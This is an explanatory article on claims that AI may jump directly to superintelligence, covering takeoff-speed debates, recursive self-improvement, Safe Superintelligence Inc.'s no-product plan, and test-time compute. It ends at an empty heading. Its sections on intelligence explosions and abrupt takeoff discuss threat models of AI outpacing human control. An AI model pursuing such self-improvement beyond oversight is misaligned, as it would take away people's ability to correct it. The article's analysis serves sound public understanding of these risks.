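# Claims that AI may leap directly to superintelligence, and how they have been received

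## What a direct leap to superintelligence means

Since 2024, people at several leading AI companies have said that AI may go from today's systems to artificial superintelligence (ASI) without staying long at human level. ASI is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually every field of thought. People usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people on a broad range of mental tasks, to come first. On 30 December 2024, Logan Kilpatrick, the product manager of Google AI Studio, posted that a "straight shot to ASI is looking more and more probable by the month", according to Windows Central's *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will look a lot like a product release* (2025).

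Such a statement can mean at least three things. It may describe a company's plan to build superintelligence as its first product and sell nothing weaker along the way. Kilpatrick ascribed this plan to Safe Superintelligence Inc., the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The opposite plan, iterative deployment, is to release a series of stronger and stronger systems and learn from their use. The statement may also be a forecast that takeoff, the field's word for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, will be short. Or it may deny that there is a human-level stage at all, because AI has jagged capabilities, meaning that a system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

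Each of these can be true while the others are false. A firm with patient investors might keep to its plan and sell nothing for fifteen years, but spend ten of them with a machine in its laboratory that is about as able as a good engineer and hardly improves. The forecast would then be wrong. A company could also sell products throughout a fast takeoff. It might release a human-level model in January, a better one every six weeks and a superintelligent one in December, with customers paying for each.

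The claim that there will be no human-level stage is harder to picture, so an example with invented numbers may help. On a scale where the median adult scores 50 and the best expert 100, a system has only two skills. Its mathematics starts at 90 and gains 20 points a year, while its ability to run a long project starts at 20 and gains 5. Its mathematics passes the best expert after six months. Its project skill reaches the median after six years, when its mathematics is at 210, and takes another ten years to reach the best expert. The two skills are never in the human range at the same time, so there is no human-level stage in any ordinary sense. Yet the system takes a decade to go from AGI, with both skills at least at the median, to superintelligence, with both at least at the level of the best expert. If the project skill had gained 50 points a year after reaching the median, this would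 have taken one year. A system whose skills all rise together does have a human-level stage, which may last a few days or a decade.

### AGI and superintelligence

The size of a leap to superintelligence depends on where it starts and what counts as superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It would have to surpass people in social skills and general wisdom as well as in creative scientific work. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding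 a conversation in real time.

Google DeepMind researchers set different thresholds in a 2026 paper, which the newsletter Faster, Please! quotes in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. They define AGI as median human performance or better on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. This is a modest threshold by comparison with the one for ASI, since the median person knows very little about subjects such as organic chemistry. ASI has to outperform groups of thousands of human experts who work together for years, which is roughly the kind of group that Bostrom had refused to count as a superintelligence. A machine much cleverer than any living person in every field would meet his definition but might still fail DeepMind's, so predicting a quick move from AGI to ASI is a much bolder claim under DeepMind's definitions.

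People disagree about whether AI has already reached AGI. Windows Central reported that when OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 broadly available in late 2024, one of the company's technical employees said it had already achieved AGI, meaning a system "better than most humans at most tasks". By that definition, the transition from AGI to superintelligence has been under way for nearly two years, and anyone who expected it to take days was wrong. The transition may not have started if AGI is defined more strictly.

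### How language models improve

Arguments for a leap lean on the ways in which present systems get better, and three technical terms come up again and again.

Pre-training is the first stage of training a language model. Engineers feed the model very large amounts of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The trained model can continue almost any passage it is given.

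Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever earns reward. In mathematics, for instance, the model might write sixteen solutions to one problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. For computer code, the reward can come from running tests. Where no program can check the result, developers use ratings by people, or by a second model that has learned to predict such ratings. The material for this stage comes largely from the model's own attempts, whereas pre-training uses text that already exists.

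Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a question, without changing its weights. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it may make many attempts and choose among them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, its attempts are independent, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. Ten attempts will then include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. In practice, attempts often share the same mistake and many questions have no reliable checker, so the real gain can be much smaller.

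### Takeoff and its speeds

The idea that the passage to superintelligence would be short is far older than these techniques. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the loop is now called recursive self-improvement. His argument gives the order of events but not their duration, so a round of improvement might take an afternoon or ten years. Later rounds might also yield less than earlier ones.

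Bostrom gave further reasons to expect a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AIs would help to build better AIs. Even without new software, hardware that doubled in speed every eighteen months would make the same AI think eight times as fast after four and a half years. He called an AI with human abilities at a higher speed "weak superintelligence". Improvements would be worth more once AI reached human level, so funding would rise. Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another, whereas each human expert has to be trained from scratch. Only the hardware argument includes a rate, and it implies a transition lasting years. Bostrom did not conclude from these arguments that superintelligence was near. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability that it would arrive by 2033 at less than 50%.

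When AGI arrives is a separate question from how long takeoff then lasts, though people often conflate the two. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders' reconstruction of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's views, combines early AGI with a slow takeoff and argues that the first makes the second more likely.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual labels for takeoff speeds. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the book defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a further marker, the crossover, after which most of the input to an AI's further growth comes from the AI itself. Usage has since shifted, and many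 people now call a takeoff of a few months fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and at most one more year to become significantly superhuman. People had called this kind of scenario slow, but the post argues that progress can be gradual, continuous and fast at once.

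Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side from Robin Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2018 he proposed using economic growth to settle the debate. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 per cent growth a year, the starting rate in his discussion, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean four years of extraordinary growth before any growth of a kind nobody has seen.

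AI Impacts searched historical estimates for cases in which output doubled without ever having doubled before within a period four times as long, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other case seems to be the period from 10,000 to 4000 BC, which includes the beginning of agriculture. A takeoff that fails Christiano's test would therefore have loose precedents, though the records for them are very thin and the doublings took millennia.

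The test rests on Christiano's argument that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that already changes growth and military power almost as much. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, agreed that there would be precursors but denied that they would necessarily have much effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical but produced next to nothing. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, which in his estimate have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

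Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while developers will work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change in design had nonetheless produced a mind that could master both farming and nuclear physics, and that AI research might find a similar change. Much of the dispute is about how far a single case, human evolution, can guide expectations about engineering, and for neither of them does that case settle the matter.

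Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until the end came suddenly, because regulation and habit would keep weaker AI from changing much. He noted that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval and rollout take up most of the time. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo also argues against inferring takeoff speed from growth figures. The objection is strong here because the forecast of a rapid move from human level to superintelligence is about AI's abilities, while Christiano's test measures its effects. If firms were slow to adopt AI, AI could take ten years to get from human level to superintelligence without world output doubling over any four-year period, and the test would still class the takeoff as fast.

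### What would count as evidence

The plan is the easiest of the three claims to check, because one can look at what a company sells, what it tells its investors, and what it does when money runs short. One paid release of a weaker system ends a straight shot, whatever the company calls it. But the fact that a company has this plan is no evidence that the plan will work, since the company could go years without selling anything and still fail to build anything.

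A forecaster who predicts a short takeoff needs to give two dates and define each in advance. Until both have passed, the evidence is indirect. The forecast would gain support if AI measurably shortened the time that AI research takes, and if progress sped up as AI systems took over more of that research. Outsiders would see this speedup if Bostrom's crossover occurred. The forecast would lose support if AI did the work of ordinary experts for a long period while each new model improved on the last by no more than before. A sudden rise on a single test is weak evidence either way, because it may reflect one skill. An employee's statement that the leap is near shows what a well-placed person believes, and its weight depends on what that person can see that outsiders cannot.

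Judging whether AI passes through a human-level stage requires testing the same system on many different tasks at about the same date and comparing its scores with those of both typical people and experts. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and MuZero, a game-playing program, were less intelligent than a chimpanzee, but that GPT-3 was better than one at a wide range of text problems and MuZero at a wide range of Atari games. If this unevenness persists from one generation of models to the next, that supports the claim that there is no human-level stage, but if the weak skills catch up while the strong ones level off near the human range, there is one.

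Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that intelligence "does not stop anywhere near the human level". This is weaker support than it may seem for the view that AI will skip a human-level stage, since AI could pass through a long one and still go far beyond it. Even without such a stage, if AI keeps improving across the board, the last of its weak skills will eventually pass the median person's, and on DeepMind's definition that is when AGI arrives. Someone who denies the stage can still maintain that little else will change on that date, because the system's other skills will have passed the human range long before.

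## Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the plan to skip products, 2024–2026

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) made the straight shot its business plan. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after taking part in a failed attempt to remove Altman, and announced his new company on 19 June. Fortune (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. According to RetailWire's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever Launches New AI Venture* (2024), Sutskever promised on X to pursue safe superintelligence "in a straight shot, with one focus, one goal, and one product".

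Safe Superintelligence's public programme was a mission statement of a little over 200 words, in which the company gave two reasons for selling no products before it built superintelligence. Management overhead and product cycles would not distract its staff, and its business model would protect safety, security and progress from commercial pressure.

Sutskever had faced commercial pressure at OpenAI. After the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI changed from mainly a research laboratory into a company built around products and revenue. This reportedly left his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. A company with customers has to use computing power to serve them, which leaves less for research, and a three-month safety test is hard to justify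 when a competitor will release its next model in two months.

The founders also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while ensuring that safety "always remains ahead". They did not say how they would compare the two, or what they would do if safety fell behind. Critics complained that the company had not described its safety plan, and Zvi Mowshowitz objected to yet another company aiming at superintelligence. Others feared a familiar pattern, in which a researcher leaves a laboratory over safety and founds a more careful one that then joins the race. Giving up products removes some of the pressure to hurry, but a company without customers may still rush because it fears that somebody else will build superintelligence first.

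### The investors

Investors were much keener, and SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. It was valued at $5 billion in September 2024, and JNS reported that a round of about $2 billion in 2025 raised the valuation to $30 billion. The company then had about 20 employees and had said it would release no product before superintelligence. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one at OpenAI. In April 2025 Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* put the valuation at $32 billion and reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the chip maker Nvidia had invested. Google had also agreed to sell SSI access to its AI chips.

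These sums are weaker evidence for the plan than they look. If a successful SSI would be worth a trillion dollars, an investor who gives it a 3 per cent chance of success can justify a price of $30 billion, ignoring the wait and the dilution from later rounds. The investment can therefore make sense even to someone who expects the company to fail. James Cham of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, which had not invested, called SSI "super-high risk" but also said that its backers might be part of changing the world.

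Sutskever's refusal to sell the company is stronger evidence of his commitment. By his own account, Meta offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and he said no. Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever took over. Some people argued that a co-founder would have been unlikely to leave a company that was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had gained a lot of cash by leaving and that nobody else at SSI had followed him to Meta. Outsiders can't tell from this how well the research was going.

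### "Maybe"

By the end of 2025 Sutskever himself was less sure of the plan. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview of 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he replied. He saw merit in the idea but gave two reasons the plan might change. The practical reason was that superintelligence might be a long way off. He didn't explain why that would matter, but a company without revenue depends on its investors' continued support. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said only that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself. His other reason was that he saw a lot of value in the most powerful AI being out in the world and having an effect there.

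Patel asked why, in that case, building superintelligence directly was the default. Sutskever replied that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race", which forces them into difficult trade-offs, while a laboratory that stays out can do its research and emerge when it is ready. His argument against the direct approach was that it is hard to convey what powerful AI is like. People can read an essay about a future system and find it interesting, he said, but that does not compare to watching the system do something.

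Patel objected on different grounds, saying he could think of no other branch of engineering in which people had made the final product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, mostly because people used both and corrected the failures they noticed. He also thought that the possible harms of superintelligence went well beyond a single malevolent machine. Nobody knows how people will use such a system, and gradual access would spread out its effects and give them time to prepare.

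The comparison has a weak point, since investigators can study the wreckage of an air crash, while the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no investigators alive. But this supports releasing weaker systems first, because people can survive their failures and learn from them. A defender of the straight shot has to argue either that weak systems teach little about strong ones or that a laboratory can find the important faults by itself. Sutskever made neither argument, and replied that even in a straight shot he would expect a gradual release, and that the plans differ only in "the first thing that you get out of the door".

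That reply answers only part of Patel's objection. A company can limit how many people a superintelligence reaches by releasing it to a hundred users, then to ten thousand, and stopping if something goes wrong, but the first hundred will still be dealing with a superintelligence. If the company releases a series of increasingly powerful systems instead, the early mistakes will also come from systems that can do less damage.

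SSI can defend its plan by pointing out that other companies sell AI. OpenAI and its competitors already release weaker systems, so the public gets used to AI whether or not SSI sells any, and one small laboratory's silence does little to reduce the world's preparedness. But what other companies learn may not apply to SSI's own system. Sutskever said that SSI differs chiefly in its technical approach, and the more different that approach is, the less SSI can learn from the failures of other companies' models.

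Later in the interview Sutskever moved further towards Patel's position. He said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect the company's plans. His reason was again that future AI is hard to imagine, even for most people who work on it. He predicted that once AI feels powerful, companies will become far more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act. If he is right, a company that hides its progress delays the reactions that he expects to make the arrival of superintelligence safer.

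### Research without customers

SSI also has to be able to afford the straight shot. Sutskever said it had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors. He argued that the gap in research money was smaller than the gap in total funding, because competitors spend much of their money on inference, which means running finished models for customers, and also need sales staff and engineers for product features. Patel answered with public estimates that companies such as OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that they spread this money over many more lines of work.

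Sutskever also pointed to earlier breakthroughs that had needed little computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used no more than 64 processors from 2017, which he said were equivalent to roughly two of today's. Patel pointed out that people adopted the transformer gradually, as it proved itself with more and more computing power. He asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would break down at scale. Sutskever maintained that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that it was on the right path, but he accepted that far more helps when a company wants to build the best possible system.

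His examples show that a good idea can start small, but they are all successes. They leave out the many ideas that worked on two processors and failed on two thousand. A company that skips products saves the cost of serving customers but gives up income that could pay for testing its ideas at a larger scale.

### Superintelligence as a fast learner

Sutskever wanted a different approach because he thought present methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expected models to keep improving and thought the companies selling them might earn stupendous revenue, but he did not expect these methods to produce the kind of system he had in mind. He divided the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, in which companies knew that more data and computing power would give better results. Another hundredfold increase in scale would make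 a difference, he said, but would not transform everything.

Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models are like the first student but even more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model with excellent test scores may introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, and then bring back the first.

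An obvious objection is that people learn quickly because evolution prepared them to. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which evolution had no time to prepare them for. He concludes that people have a better way of learning in general, and that a machine could have one too. His argument makes it plausible that such a method exists, although he said that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make them harder to match. The argument is not evidence that SSI has found the method. Sutskever said he had many opinions on the matter but could not discuss them freely.

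Sutskever was more open about one possible ingredient, a value function, which estimates during a task whether things are going well. In the simplest reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it receives a score, which may take thousands of steps. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows right away that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive also senses immediately how badly it is going, and can drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he said developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly, so by his account they can't be the whole solution.

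His idea of superintelligence follows from this emphasis on learning. The term AGI, he said, arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as a chess program that could beat the world champion but do nothing else. Researchers wanted a system that could do everything, and pre-training seemed to provide it, because more pre-training made a model better at almost every task at once. He thinks the ideas of AGI and pre-training both went too far. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience, as people do on the job.

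The system Sutskever hopes to build would still have much to learn when it was released, so its release would include a period of trial and error. He compared it to a superintelligent 15-year-old, a great and eager student who knows very little and could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated the idea as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

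Current language models do not learn in this way. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* explains that a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends, and that a document supplied by a user is held in a separate window of text that is lost when the conversation ends. The model can use the document until then, but its weights do not change. A month of work in a hospital would change a system with continual learning, as it changes a junior doctor.

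Patel saw two ways such a learner could become superintelligent. It might become better than people at machine-learning research and improve its own method of learning, which is recursive self-improvement. Or a company might place copies in jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learn. Suppose, for example, that a thousand copies each spend six months in a different job, learning no faster than a person would. If the company can merge the lessons without loss, it then has one model with 500 years of working experience across a thousand occupations. That is far more than any person has, even though no copy had to be cleverer than its human colleagues.

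This example depends entirely on the merging. Teaching a network something new can damage what it learned before, and Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, a Hebrew report of August 2026, mentions that earlier attempts to train models while in use had caused them to lose information or safety restraints uncontrollably. Sutskever expected competition to produce specialists rather than one model that did every job. One company's AI might excel at litigation and another's at some other complicated field, because each would have spent a great deal on learning its specialty. Patel objected that a company with the first such learner could simply put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that it would not happen. He gave little reason for the intuition, and Patel's argument seems stronger if copying and merging take few resources.

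Continual learning also makes it harder to distinguish a straight shot from iterative deployment. If the system has to work among people before it becomes a good doctor or programmer, SSI would have to release it before it gained most of its superhuman abilities. SSI could sell a learner that initially does most jobs worse than existing models and still say that its first product is a superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, that claim would be false until the system had done much of its learning.

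Learning after release also makes safety harder to ensure. Testers can examine the system that leaves the laboratory, but a year later its weights will have changed in response to experiences that nobody chose for that purpose. The promise that safety will stay ahead of capability then has to cover versions of the system that did not exist during testing. Patel's point about learning from failures applies especially to such a system, because much of what needs testing only emerges through use.

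### Nvidia's investment and the expected model

SSI remained almost silent for another eight months. On 27 July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia that would increase its computing power "by an order of magnitude", according to the joint press release (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI said the increase would take twelve months and that its research was now worth scaling, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Until then SSI had used Google's chips, according to *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026), and it had shown no product or public demonstration in two years.

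Sutskever had told Patel that a modest amount of computing power was enough to prove an idea and that far more would help to build the best system, so a request for ten times as much suggests that SSI believes it has proved its idea. Nvidia's support is some further evidence of this, since the company invested after gaining what it called "rare access" to the research. But Nvidia also sells the chips, and Globes judged that the money would probably return to Nvidia through SSI's purchases. The press release contains no experimental result that an outsider could check.

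Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, and published totals for SSI's funding differ. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) and several other outlets give $5 billion for Nvidia's share. Singh, citing The Economist, puts the total at $8 billion, which matches the $3 billion that Sutskever mentioned in 2025 plus Nvidia's $5 billion. Globes gives a total of $7 billion, including about $5 billion from Nvidia, which would leave about $2 billion from other investors. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of more than $7 billion but gives no breakdown. The $8 billion total is the most consistent of these figures, though it depends on an unconfirmed amount for Nvidia. Many of the reports also gave a $32 billion valuation, the same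 figure Reuters had reported in April 2025.

Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had gained access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name its maker. The next day Globes reported that Baker expected the release by early the following week. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though Sutskever himself said nothing.

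Rumours about the technology centred on continual learning. Unnamed experts told Globes that SSI seemed to have found a way to update a model's weights while it read a document. A University of Toronto researcher wrote that he had tried an anonymous company's model and that it knew everything he had written in fifteen years. This is weak evidence for continual learning, because a conventional model could search a person's old writings and add the relevant passages to its context window, and a user might not notice the difference. In its Hebrew report, Globes also quoted a sceptical AI consultant, under a heading about constant learning as a possible obstacle.

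News coverage from September and early October does not seem to mention a release. Singh, writing in October about new AI laboratories with few commercial products, treats SSI as a leading example and mentions no model. Baker may have been wrong about the August date, or the company may have postponed the release or limited it to a few testers.

SSI has kept its old description of itself. In its July press release, eight months after Sutskever had answered "Maybe", the company again called itself "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab", with one goal and one product. Either he had returned to the original plan or the company had not updated its standard description. Even releasing a paid product might not settle whether SSI had followed that plan, since it could call an eager learner a superintelligence and outsiders would then argue about whether the word applied.

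### The plan and the speed of takeoff

Going two years without a product is a weaker test of SSI's plan than it may seem. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 new AI laboratories founded within two years, and that fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. Most presumably had nothing ready to sell. SSI will test its plan only when it has a system that customers would pay for and must decide whether to withhold it. If Baker was right, that may have happened in August 2026.

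The case shows that a company can finance a straight shot for at least two years if its founder has Sutskever's reputation. It also shows that skipping products does not remove commercial pressure. Investors can press for a release as customers do, and a company that needs ten times as much computing power depends on whoever supplies it. Sutskever's own doubts are a stronger argument against the plan, because nobody had more reason to defend it. He came to think that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI early, and less than a year after Kilpatrick's post he would say only that he might stick to the straight shot.

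In November 2025, Sutskever said that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He gave no figure for how long it would take to go from human level to superintelligence. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible once such systems were at work, but also said that the world is big and that its parts move at different speeds.

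Sutskever doubted one common argument for a very fast takeoff, in which a company runs a million copies of its best researcher. When Patel asked what a million copies of Sutskever would achieve, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from one another. He also complained that the whole industry had fixated on self-improving AI for lack of other ideas, and said he would prefer to build an AI that robustly cares about sentient life. These views are compatible with wanting superintelligence to be the company's first product.

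Secrecy makes the speed of progress harder to judge from outside. Suppose that SSI's systems improve steadily for ten years, passing the level of an ordinary engineer in the sixth and becoming superintelligent in the tenth. If the company shows nothing until then, the public will see a sudden leap, while its staff will have seen four years of gradual progress between those two levels. For most of that time, failing research would look the same to the public. SSI could help outsiders judge its progress, without selling anything, by publishing how many hours its system and a person each need to learn an unfamiliar job, and whether one copy of the system can pass what it learns to another without loss.

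## Logan Kilpatrick's post of December 2024 and the argument from test-time compute

Sutskever was raising money for his own company, SSI, when he promised a straight shot. Logan Kilpatrick, whose post of 30 December 2024 made the phrase widely known, worked for a competitor. He led product for Google AI Studio, a website where programmers try out and build with Google's AI models. According to News Minimalist's *Google AI leader sees new path to superintelligence through scaling compute*, he had earlier led developer relations at OpenAI. He knew Google's and OpenAI's products well, but nothing suggests that he had inside knowledge of SSI's research.

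His first post ended with "this is what Ilya saw", which plays on a running joke about what Sutskever had seen at OpenAI before he turned against Altman. In the rest of the thread, which Windows Central quotes, Kilpatrick admitted that he had thought SSI's plan unlikely to work. He wrote that a company that gets "the flywheel spinning on models/products" can build "a real moat". Customers bring in money and feedback, which the company uses to make a better model, and that model attracts more customers. SSI seemed to be giving up this lasting advantage. Kilpatrick changed his mind because scaling test-time compute had worked.

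Kilpatrick still expected AGI to arrive, and thought it would "look a lot like a product release", with many versions and similar products from competitors within a short time. He welcomed this as probably the best outcome for humanity. This seems to clash with his first post, since a company that sells AGI has sold something weaker than superintelligence. But the two predictions are compatible if they concern different companies, since Google and OpenAI could sell AGI while SSI sold nothing and carried on to superintelligence.

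Kilpatrick was also less committed to the straight shot than his first post suggests. When questioned, he said he was still more bullish on iterating, though a straight shot might work too. Business Insider's *A top Google product leader thinks a new approach to AI could* (2024) included this qualification when it covered the thread the next day. Windows Central, which picked up the story from Business Insider, left it out. The site Best of AI kept it in a summary of the Business Insider article, but wrote that the new approach could bypass AGI. Kilpatrick had talked about skipping products, and said in the same thread that AGI was still coming. The summary turned a remark about one company's plan into a claim that AI might never pass through a human-level stage.

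Few reactions to the thread are on record. Windows Central's forum page for its article has no replies. People argued far more about test-time compute itself, usually without mentioning Kilpatrick. About two weeks after the thread, in his newsletter *AI #99*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed how far to trust such predictions in general. He called people at the leading laboratories biased sources, but was very confident that they believed what they were saying about future AI and that they knew important things outsiders did not. By contrast, he assumes that a company's praise for its own product is empty hype until proven otherwise. Kilpatrick was praising someone else's plan, so the thread was probably not ordinary sales talk. But Google was also working on reasoning models, and it stood to gain if people believed that such models would keep getting better.

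### Three ways to use test-time compute

When Kilpatrick posted, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to improve their models, according to press reports, because they were running out of high-quality text for training. Altman denied that developers had reached a limit. Test-time compute offered a way to make progress even if they had.

The first is long reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers makes the model better at writing out intermediate steps, noticing mistakes and trying different approaches. Before this training, a model may do no better by writing ten pages about a problem than by writing half a page, but afterward the extra pages help. One early comparison, by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, found that the trained model could make good use of reasoning about thirty times as long as before.

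A developer can also run the model many times and choose an answer by vote. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5 per cent, fifty attempts have about a 92 per cent chance of including a right answer. But on average only two or three of the fifty answers will be right, and the developer needs a way to identify them.

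A vote among a model's attempts finds the right answer only if the wrong answers are scattered. If the model is right 30 per cent of the time and spreads the rest over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. If it is right only 5 per cent of the time and makes the same mistake 20 per cent of the time, fifty attempts will produce about ten votes for the mistake and two or three for the right answer. Another thousand attempts would make the mistake even more likely to win.

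The third way is to use a checker. If a program can recognise a right answer, as it can by running tests on computer code, the 92 per cent becomes the real success rate. A checker that can judge unfinished work helps even more. If a problem has ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, a whole attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so without a checker the model would have to write about 10,000 steps for each success. If a checker rejects every bad step at once, the model needs two tries per step on average, or twenty in all. Chess programs have long searched in a similar way, scoring positions in the middle of a game and spending their time on the promising ones. By early 2025, though, several developers of reasoning models seem to have found that scoring individual steps did not yet work well for language models. They got better results by letting the model write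 freely at length and rewarding it for the final answer.

### Equal gains for tenfold costs

Charts of test-time compute usually show accuracy rising in a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it stands for ten times as much computation. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warned that many people were misreading these charts as evidence of steady progress. He explained in a later analysis that a straight line on such a chart means equal improvements need exponentially more tokens.

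OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, is an example. Ord reads it as showing that using a hundred times as much computation per question raised the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from about 20 to about 80 per cent. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If a score of 20 per cent cost $1 a question, 50 per cent would cost $10 and 80 per cent $100. The trend could not continue through another tenfold increase, because the score would exceed 100 per cent.

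The formula for repeated attempts shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a model taking a test of 100 problems succeeds at least one time in ten on 20 of them, between one time in ten and one in a hundred on another 20, between one in a hundred and one in a thousand on the next 20, and so on. With a perfect checker, the model solves most of the first 20 in ten attempts per problem, most of the next 20 as well in a hundred, and most of the 20 after that in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds about 20 points. Long reasoning works differently, but it too has to reach problems on which success is increasingly rare.

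By the same formula, more attempts do not help if p is zero. If p is one in a million, the model needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and test-time compute to giving the employee more time for the job. More time helps someone who already has most of the necessary skills. A model needs a higher p to go far beyond people on problems that it almost never solves.

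### What o1 and o3 showed

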